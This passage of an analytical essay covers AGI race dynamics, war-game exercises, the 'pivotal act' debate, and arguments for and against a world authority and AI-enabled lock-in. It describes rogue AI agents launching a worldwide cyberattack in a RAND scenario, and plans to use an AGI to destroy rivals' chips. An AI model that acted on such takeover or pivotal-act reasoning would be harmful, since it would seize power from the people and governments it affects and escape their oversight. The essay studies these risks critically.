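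Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of striking first. Each makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps rivals cooperate, and does so in the RAND model if they can punish cheating and care enough about the future. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game once he includes dangers that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

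In all three models, therefore, restraint depends on how large the shared dangers are compared with the prize, but none of the models can measure either. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, though they acknowledge that real governments may not. If Washington puts the shared danger at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate, and Washington will expect this and accelerate too.

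### How a race could cause a war nobody planned

A government might start a war over AI without deciding to attack a data centre. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was falling behind might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Several countries have recently promised to keep humans in charge, but it isn't clear that every nuclear power would do so.

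If one side has secretly disabled the other's defences with a cyberattack, both may enter a confrontation believing they would win. Fear of a disarming strike could also make leaders quick to fire, even if no AI could carry one out. Such misjudgements are a more plausible route to nuclear war than a planned strike on a data centre, because nobody has to decide that the war is worth fighting.

AI might also make some of these mistakes less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that faster development of AGI could stabilise relations between the great powers. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could help governments monitor arms agreements, and that it might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. But governments would have to get through years of relying on AI that was good enough to trust but still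 made mistakes a person would have avoided.

### Whether disbelief keeps the danger low

Much of the danger depends on leaders believing that a rival could build superintelligence, and many don't seem to believe it. A government that doesn't expect an American project to succeed has little reason to bomb it. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China didn't yet appear bent on racing to build superintelligence. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

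In the *Import AI* issue that discusses the RAND framework, Clark describes a trap for people who want to warn governments about AI. If experts persuade leaders that AGI will transform the world, they may also persuade them that attacking a rival is worthwhile if it lets them get AGI first or keep it. If the experts keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared. He thinks the case for informing people is weaker than it first appears.

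Disbelief is an unreliable protection because it could end suddenly. IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely and learn a good deal about them, since American security probably won't prevent it. One impressive result could change minds in Beijing within weeks. The Chinese government would then face a large shift in power with little time to prepare defences or negotiate agreements, both of which it could have done if its leaders had taken the possibility seriously for the previous ten years.

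The effect of partial belief is harder to assess. A RAND abstract, which an Argentine defence university posted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks. At 30% confidence that a rival is about to dominate the world, a cautious leader may wait for better information, while a frightened one may consider the risk far too high.

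Leaders would also have less to fear from falling behind if their country could survive it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose making a country's AI industry more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could withstand a period in which the rival was ahead. In the earlier example, a government that counted the rival's success as a loss of 40 instead of 100 would gain only 2 from the cyberattack and lose 3, so attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

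### What happens in simulated crises

No state has yet faced this decision, so researchers have used a war game to simulate it. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game, which is about a race to radically transformative AI, in 2024. Katzke and Futerman report that players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game's designers expect states that fall behind to feel justified in attacking, because without a treaty already protecting other countries' independence, the leader's AI would look like a threat to the existence of every state that wasn't its ally.

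In RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises, participants play members of a committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on security. In the Two Moonshots scenario, from the *Infinite Potential* series, they first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for direct government support.

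The participants focused on finding out what was happening, both at home and in China. They wanted the government to have enough expertise to understand frontier AI and a framework for working with the companies that develop it. Their response was much calmer than the one in Gruetzemacher's game, though in their scenario a Chinese project was just starting and had a year to run, and an American company was apparently ahead of it.

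In the Robot Insurgency scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, another simulated committee had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It was important to establish who or what was responsible. A government could easily mistake an accident with its own AI, or an attack by agents that nobody controlled, for sabotage by a rival. MAIM would make this mistake more dangerous, because governments would already expect sabotage.

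Exercises like these are good for learning what decision-makers would want to know, but they are poor evidence of how likely a war is. The designers choose the premises, and if they build a game around a decisive race, the players have to take that idea seriously. People who play American officials can show how Americans might argue with one another, but not how the Chinese leadership would respond to what they decide. Players also don't risk losing a city, so they may be more aggressive than real leaders, or just less frightened.

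### Washington and Beijing in 2026

President Trump's public statements in 2026 come close to the belief that Burdette and Demelash find most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so. A Chinese official who took this literally would conclude that China was about to lose something it could never get back. But Trump often talks this way about trade too, and foreign governments have had years of practice in discounting it.

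Later that month the two governments began to talk about the risks. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned another exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). On 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

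An incident channel could help with accidents and false alarms. If a Chinese data centre failed during a crisis, Beijing could ask Washington about it before assuming sabotage. Washington could also warn Beijing if an American AI agent had got loose on Chinese networks. But officials would have to believe what they were told, and a government that had sabotaged the data centre would also deny it.

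## How the attempt could leave fewer survivable futures

A bid for sole power could do lasting harm even without violence. People who expect the winner to take everything will rush, and rushing a dangerous technology can kill everyone, no matter who wins.

### What haste does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

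In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Governments that expected the winner to rule them would probably be near the top of this scale. They might even prefer a disaster to the rival's victory, a possibility the model leaves out.

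With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows how capable either of them is. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would add a point to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to lower its safety.

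The risk of disaster also depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level in this example is half that capability, so the weakest teams take the most risks. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If they are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If they are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

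The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 23% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. At an enmity of 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 0 to 60%, even if nobody knows anyone's capability.

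In all these cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions, so the teams gain nothing from the extra risk they take.

A project that openly aimed at dominance would raise enmity, and its rivals' spies would supply the information. Secrecy could limit that information, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build trust and agree to slow down. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology or merging projects. The model is so simple that its exact percentages mean little. For example, each team chooses its safety level only once, and precautions never help it build a better system, though they sometimes do in real engineering. But the model gives good reason to think that fear of a rival's victory makes a race more dangerous, even if every team would use its victory well.

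### Powers that outlast the emergency

Katzke and Futerman point out that a race has to be fast and secret, so the public has no say in it. Outside experts can't look for flaws in a system they don't know about, and employees with doubts have nobody they can legally tell. The government would probably also want unusual powers, for example to requisition computing, watch its scientists and spy on anyone who might be building something similar.

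Two measures from the Second World War show how differently such powers can end. American censors read international telegrams during the war. In August 1945 the army asked the three main telegraph companies to go on handing over copies, and the programme, later called SHAMROCK, continued in secret until 1975. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, and people could fight these because they knew about them. Police were still demanding the cards in 1950, when a motorist called Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The appeal judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police, and a newly elected government abolished the cards in 1952.

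In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that constitutional limits routinely give way in a crisis. Central governments have taken power from states or provinces even in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Fascist and communist movements used crises to seize power in Germany, Italy and Russia. Somin grants that federalism has often limited centralisation, so he expects a federal constitution to restrain a world government somewhat, but not reliably.

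When a war ends, people can ask for their old liberties back. But if a project won sole power, its owners would always have an argument for keeping their emergency powers, because somebody else could still build a rival system next year or in fifty years. Defensive measures carry a similar danger. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that the monitoring and enforcement needed to stop people misusing a technology can centralise power, which a totalitarian group might then capture.

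### What planning a drastic act does to trust

Some people who worry about AI have concluded that whoever first builds a safe AGI should use it to stop everyone else from building AGI. They call this a "pivotal act", meaning one drastic action that secures the world. Their usual example is destroying the specialised chips that other projects need. A group that could do this at will would have much of the power of a world authority.

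The AI researcher Andrew Critch sets out their reasoning in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). They argue that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with great care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They conclude that the first group should shut the others down by force. Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. On the way to AGI, it would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

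He also thinks the plan would do harm years before anyone could carry it out. The group would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions wouldn't want to work with it. As it grew, its members would know one another less well and start to suspect that colleagues with more ordinary opinions were disloyal. If it ever got a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In the meantime, people who left would take news of the plan with them, and other companies would start to fear sabotage, and perhaps injury to their staff. Those companies would then race harder. In the safety model, this is higher enmity.

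Critch wants humanity to have some way of shutting down a runaway AI. He suggests electromagnetic pulse devices, which could destroy computer hardware without explosives. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones who plan to build or use these devices.

One reader replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour a pivotal act generally know that the United Nations would be a better body to carry it out, but they don't expect to persuade it to care. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed reaching the same result through many smaller acts by many institutions. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a more secure internet with a worldwide network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment running a rogue AI.

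Yudkowsky was unconvinced, and in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run most AI) to be frank about how frightening such acts are; proposals often sound less frightening only because they are vaguer.

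He is right that any organization that could switch off computers everywhere would be close to a world authority, whoever set it up. But Critch's point about trust still holds. Governments would have less to fear from a network they had designed together in the open than from one a company had built in secret.

Another participant in the discussion distinguished two senses of "safer". A careful project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to follow if someone careless builds the next AGI. The same participant objected to making the subject taboo, since people who suddenly needed such a plan would have to improvise one. Some critics say that single heroic interventions never decide anything in real life. *Pivotal acts means something specific* replies that AGI has no close precedent, so a rule of thumb from ordinary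 politics can't show whether AGI is an exception.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely disaster is if nobody attempts the act. Suppose that planning the act adds five percentage points to the risk by destroying trust, and that the act has a 20% chance of halving the original risk. If that risk was 90%, the plan removes 9 points on average (0.2 × 45) and adds 5, so it lowers the risk by 4 points overall. If the risk was 10%, the plan removes only 1 point and still adds 5, so it raises the risk by 4. Critch's account of how such teams would behave is a prediction, as nobody has studied one, and his critics' confidence that regulation would fail has no firmer basis.

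### If the attempt fails

A bid for sole power can fail without a war. The AI might turn out to be much less capable than its builders hoped, or a leak might force the government to cancel the project. But the world wouldn't go back to how it was. Other governments would have learned what the bidder wanted to do to them, and they would prepare for a second attempt. They might also have stolen half the technology.

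Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody tries to build a world authority, 90% after a successful attempt and 70% after a failed one. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the overall chance of survival is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%. The attempt therefore makes survival less likely, even though success would make it more likely. It would improve the odds of survival only if its chance of success were above 50%. People who think only about the world they hope to create overlook the lower chance of survival if they fail.

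Lost trust would affect later agreements even if the bidder had sincerely changed its mind. In Abraham and colleagues' model, with the larger shared danger, a country did better by being cautious only if it thought the other was more than 53% likely to be cautious. If a failed bid lowered both countries' estimates from 60% to 40%, both would accelerate, even though the technology and the dangers hadn't changed. Restraint would survive the same drop in Katzke and Futerman's example, where the threshold was one in nine, or about 11%. The damage would therefore be worst where cooperation was already fragile.

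The next race could be more dangerous too. In the safety model, if the failed bid raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 and everyone's capability was public, the risk of disaster would rise from 23% to 42%. Governments that had treated AI as a commercial matter might also put it under military control, where outsiders would find it harder to inspect.

After 1945 the United States tried to limit the number of nuclear powers by keeping its atomic secrets, which gave Britain, an ally, one more reason to build its own bomb. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but a 1946 US law ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to make its own bomb, and it tested one in 1952. It might have done so anyway, because, among other reasons, it wanted prestige and doubted that the United States would always defend Europe.

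Failed bids can also lead to better cooperation. Bostrom notes that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both grew directly out of world wars. After 1945, however, the victors occupied the states that had tried to conquer their neighbours and could rewrite those states' constitutions. A nuclear power whose bid had failed would probably still have its government and its weapons, so other states would have to negotiate with it.

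### The outside checks that would disappear

A successful bid would leave no outside world, which people have often relied on to limit the harm that bad governments do. Bostrom lists several ways it does this: a failing state loses ground to competitors, other states may intervene, some of its people emigrate, technology comes in from abroad, and foreign examples inspire reformers. None of these checks would work against a bad world authority.

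Somin thinks the example of the West played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that Spain and Portugal's move to democracy probably helped inspire the changes in Latin America in the 1980s. Without a better-run country to point to, people under a bad government would find it harder to show that anything better was possible.

He puts even more weight on emigration, which he calls voting with one's feet. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people have little reason to study the issues. Someone who moves abroad does change which government they live under, so they have a strong reason to learn about it first. A world authority would remove that choice.

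Somin concedes that a world government might also open borders that national governments now keep closed, and Bostrom suggests that a good authority could preserve a variety of societies within it. People could then leave a badly run region for a better one, and regions could learn from one another. This would help the many people who can't easily move abroad today. But the freedom to move would protect them only from their regional governments. If the central authority went bad, it could close the internal borders and end the variety of societies.

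### How totalitarian rule has ended

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst case, totalitarianism, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments tried to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers, and killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to keep power.

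No totalitarian state has lasted very long so far. War, resistance and failed succession plans have usually brought them down, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union's later leaders were less ruthless than Stalin, and a reader's summary of Caplan's view in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* attributes the collapse of communism to this loss of nerve, which culminated in Gorbachev.

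In extracts he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan calls his explanation the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if it passes power to people who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind. Those leaders then see that people abroad are richer and happier, and begin to doubt the system they are about to inherit.

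A world authority wouldn't face this dilemma, because there would be no freer countries to fall behind or to learn from. It could keep its future leaders as ignorant as it liked. Technology could make succession easier still. In Somin's summary of Caplan's examples, surveillance could expose a plot before it began, personality tests could screen out disloyal successors, and longer lifespans could make successions rarer. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

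In another extract, quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours doesn't think such outcomes particularly likely, because a regime that tried to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. A regime that inherited a world authority would face much less resistance.

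The importance of succession is also open to doubt. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way before they grow old. But Stalin and Mao both died in office, so an average over all dictators may be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

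### The arithmetic of going bad

These figures are illustrative. Suppose a benevolent world authority has a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year, and a bad one never recovers. The chance that it has turned bad within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 1% a year, the chance reaches 63% within a century. (Somin uses the 1% figure in his essay but gives the answer as 37%, which is the chance that the authority stays good.)

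The result is very different if people can recover from bad rule. With a 0.1% yearly chance of turning bad and a 1% yearly chance of recovery, good periods last 1,000 years on average and bad ones 100. In the long run the world spends 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, of its time under bad rule. If the chance of recovery is 0.01% a year, bad periods last 10,000 years on average and take up about 91% of the time. Designers who worked only on preventing a good authority from going bad would neglect the chance of recovery, which matters just as much.

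All this assumes that the yearly chances never change. If the 0.1% chance of turning bad fell by 1% of its value each year as the institutions matured, the chance that the authority would ever turn bad would be just under 10%. The informal reading of history in *Singleton* supports such a decline, but long-established institutions can still fail. Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out that Venezuela held competitive elections for decades before it slid into autocracy in this century.

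The same arithmetic applies to a world of separate states. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if such a world has any fixed yearly chance of falling into a condition that nobody can reverse, it will eventually do so. They call this lock-in, meaning an event before which some important feature of the future is uncertain and after which far fewer outcomes are likely. Human extinction therefore counts. So the yearly chances matter more than the certainty of disaster in the very long run, and the danger of a world authority depends largely on whether bad rule could be permanent.

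### Whether past regimes make permanence unlikely

No regime has yet made its rule permanent. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on the historian Bret Devereaux's blog ACOUP, lists Greek tyrannies with their dates. No family on the list ruled past a third generation. The Cypselids ruled Corinth for three generations, from 657 to 582 BC, and the tyranny of Polycrates of Samos lasted only for his own reign. Finnveden and colleagues cite the Aztec empire, which the Spanish and their allies conquered after about a century, and Hitler's intended "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years.

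These regimes all had neighbours, though, so isolated states are better evidence. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for more than 250 years, mostly with little foreign contact, and fell fifteen years after American warships arrived in 1853. They also had serious troubles at home, but the timing suggests that isolation had protected them. Egypt's Old Kingdom shows that a state can collapse without an outside enemy. It had no strong rival nearby and lasted about five centuries, but broke up around 2200 BC as provincial governors grew more powerful and the Nile floods probably failed. One reader of *Singleton* argues that wars of secession and ethnic conflicts already happen within states, and that a world government would have more groups to hold together.

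Another calculation, also with invented figures, illustrates how much outside pressure might matter. Suppose a type of tyranny has a 2% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. Foreign intervention accounts for 0.8 percentage points of this, the death of leaders for 0.6, rebellion for 0.4 and everything else for 0.2. A world tyranny that removed only the foreign threat would last about 83 years on average. If it also removed the risks from leaders' deaths and rebellion, it would last about 500. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a total risk of ending below about one in 1.4 million a year. There is no historical example of anything close to that, so an argument that a bad authority would be permanent has to depend on new technology.

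### Whether AI could make institutions last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all the usual causes of collapse. An institution could store its founders' aims in digital minds, or even in emulations of the founders' brains, and consult those minds about situations nobody had foreseen. Writing preserves far less, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored copies accurate, and spreading them over many sites would protect them from any local disaster.

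Machines would then do all the work the institution needed to survive, so it would no longer need loyal soldiers or officials. The machines' aims might drift as they learned new things, but the institution could often reset them to an earlier version or have several copies vote on important decisions. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of judging wrongly, a majority vote among three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, the vote is wrong about once in 80 million decisions, but voting can't correct a flaw that all the copies share.

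Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and from settling parts of space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues think it could carry out enough surveillance to do this if it already had unchallenged military and economic power. They claim such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

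*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such institutions would be feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. It assumes that people will learn to align AI reliably, which nobody can do yet. It expresses the least confidence about drift, because it can't identify and rule out every source of it. Earlier versions of the argument were much weaker. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a much more detailed case, but it still predicts how machines that don't exist would behave over periods longer than the history of the human species.

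Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds some reasons to expect stability. New inventions have often upset old powers, but this would stop at technological maturity, a hypothetical point when people or machines had invented every major technology. Better forecasting would make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake. And if defence became permanently easier than attack, perhaps because nobody could conquer a well-defended star system, whoever held power could keep it indefinitely. But if settlers reached distant stars before a world authority controlled them, the authority might never be able to conquer them, and power would stay permanently divided.

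The measures that make an institution stable could also stop it from learning that it is wrong. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a very cautious institution might prevent any reasoning that could change its values, and so end progress in philosophy. If the Greeks in Arbital's example had built such an institution, it would have prevented any later argument from changing their love of glorious death in battle.

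An authority could make itself secure gradually, first for a few decades and then for a few centuries, as its technology improved and its leaders became surer of their values. That would leave some time to discover mistakes, though people might also miss their last chance to correct them. Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability might be good, for instance to protect basic human rights, and that an institution could resist all changes except a few kinds it endorsed, such as changes made by democratic vote. Its founders would still have to decide in advance who could vote and what a vote could change.

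## The case for a world authority despite the dangers

Advocates who make the best case for a world authority acknowledge that it could go wrong and that building one would be dangerous, but they compare those dangers with the danger of never having one.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

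His main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort could produce. But suppose anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant explaining the danger to them. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the world's metal, glass and batteries. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed hundreds of cities.

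Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which resembles today's world, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

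He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation, as with the easy bomb.
- Powerful states gain a strong incentive to do something devastating. If submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, for example, each superpower might have been able to destroy the other's weapons by striking first.
- Huge numbers of people gain by doing a little harm each, and the total is devastating. Climate change would be like this if the same emissions warmed the world by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.
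- A technology has a hidden danger that causes a disaster by accident. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute.

### Why he turns to policing and government

There are two ways to prevent these disasters without a new kind of government, but Bostrom thinks neither offers enough protection. The first is to restrict invention. Stopping it everywhere would be nearly impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

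The second is to change people's motives. This could help a lot if the danger came from two superpowers, but much less if anyone with a grudge could cause a disaster. He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would take. Suppose it could take anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving their number prevents a disaster only if there were enough of them before and too few afterwards. A halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, and the range covers six factors, so this happens in 0.3/6, or 5%, of cases.

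That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attempt in advance. In an example he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything they record to a computer, which alerts an officer if the wearer seems to be acting suspiciously. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

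Policing within each country wouldn't stop governments from attacking each other. It would also fail if someone released a plague from even one country that had refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom therefore thinks general protection would also need global governance strong enough to overrule states on such matters. This could come from powerful international institutions or, in theory, from one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. It wouldn't need to make states cooperate on anything else, so it could be close to the minimal authority that is easiest to defend morally.

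He doubts the world could wait for a clear threat before building any of this. International agreements can take decades and a surveillance system would take years, but a blogger could publish instructions for a new weapon in an afternoon. One answer is to build the system early and leave most of it switched off.

### Bostrom's own warnings

Even a system kept on standby, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is dangerous. A despotic government could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unpopular opinions. People who knew they were always being recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would also be a single point of failure if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it. More domestic surveillance could even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that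 were very good at taxing and conscripting their own people.

He suggests reducing these dangers by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and by showing each official only the information they need. But he says more research is needed on whether this would work in practice, and he doesn't judge whether the remedy would be worth having overall. Bostrom claims that mass surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently dangerous black ball appeared, not that governments should introduce it today. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss this distinction.

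The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely a black ball is, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to things like the easy bomb, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's imaginary examples show that some conceivable inventions would be too dangerous for a world of independent states, but they can't show that the urn contains any. Protective technology might also arrive in time.

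Trying to create a world authority by force also gives rivals a reason to strike first, which is Bostrom's second kind of vulnerability. He suggests that a reckless race to build superintelligence may be a real example. An attempt to protect the world from catastrophic technologies could therefore cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

### The nuclear argument

Nuclear weapons are a less speculative reason to want a world authority, because they already exist. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that if several states have nuclear weapons and no authority above them can stop their use, there will eventually be a nuclear war.

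How serious this is depends on the yearly risk, and estimates differ widely. Bostrom cites one calculation, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the chance of war had always been very low. An even chance of war over the 42 years from 1949 to 1991 would be about 1.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years would be about 81%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%. Some nuclear wars would also fall far short of causing human extinction.

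Craig concludes that only a world state could reliably end the danger. It would have to take every state's nuclear weapons and stop anyone from building more, because a state that hid even a few missiles could defy it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 1946 that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not enough. Hans Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament amounted to creating a world government.

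Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with a world of fully independent states. In his account, which Craig summarises, political units have grown throughout history because more powerful weapons left smaller units unable to protect their people. In the Second World War, industrial weapons overwhelmed states the size of France or Germany, and only continental powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union seemed large enough to be secure. Nuclear missiles then made even continental states too small to protect their citizens.

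Deudney thinks a world state could kill its own citizens with impunity, so he would rather have a federation in which no one has supreme power. States would stay separate, and nobody could use the most destructive weapons without the agreement of several independent authorities. Since the federation would have no foreign enemies, he thinks it could do without the army and the secrecy that make ordinary states dangerous.

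Craig replies that the United States is the only country that could lead such an arrangement, so Russia and China would see it as American rule and refuse to join. If they stayed out, the federation would need an army after all. Even if everyone joined, it would need a lot of power to find hidden bombs. These are good objections to Deudney, but Craig's own world state faces some of the same problems. He accepts that no great power will join a world state that another one controls, and that the changes needed to end the danger of nuclear war could make such a war more likely in the meantime. His answer is a compromise that all the nuclear powers would have to reach before a war rather than after it. His argument therefore supports an authority that states create together, but not one state's attempt to rule the others.

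### Whether unity would make extinction less likely

A world authority might reduce other dangers besides nuclear war. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, Jebari and Adler (2025) consider extinction risks in general. They defend the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is higher now than ever before, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level.

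The hypothesis matters because a risk that never fell would probably end humanity fairly soon. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible social collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same for ten centuries, the chance of such a catastrophe over that period would be 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. Preventing one catastrophe would then only give humanity some time before the next. Believers in the time of perils therefore need to explain what would make the risk fall, and the philosopher David Thorstad has complained that they usually offer something vague, such as greater wisdom.

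The explanation that Jebari and Adler offer is a "world system of governance". It would work in three ways:

- It would make war between great powers less likely. Only great powers have enough weapons to threaten human survival.
- It would end the rivalry that makes governments develop dangerous technology carelessly even in peacetime. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox for use as a weapon, and one of its biological weapons facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979.
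- It would help countries work together. In the Covid-19 pandemic they hoarded protective equipment and spread false stories about foreign vaccines. They might also be afraid to let a rival build a system for deflecting asteroids, because it could be used to aim one at the Earth.

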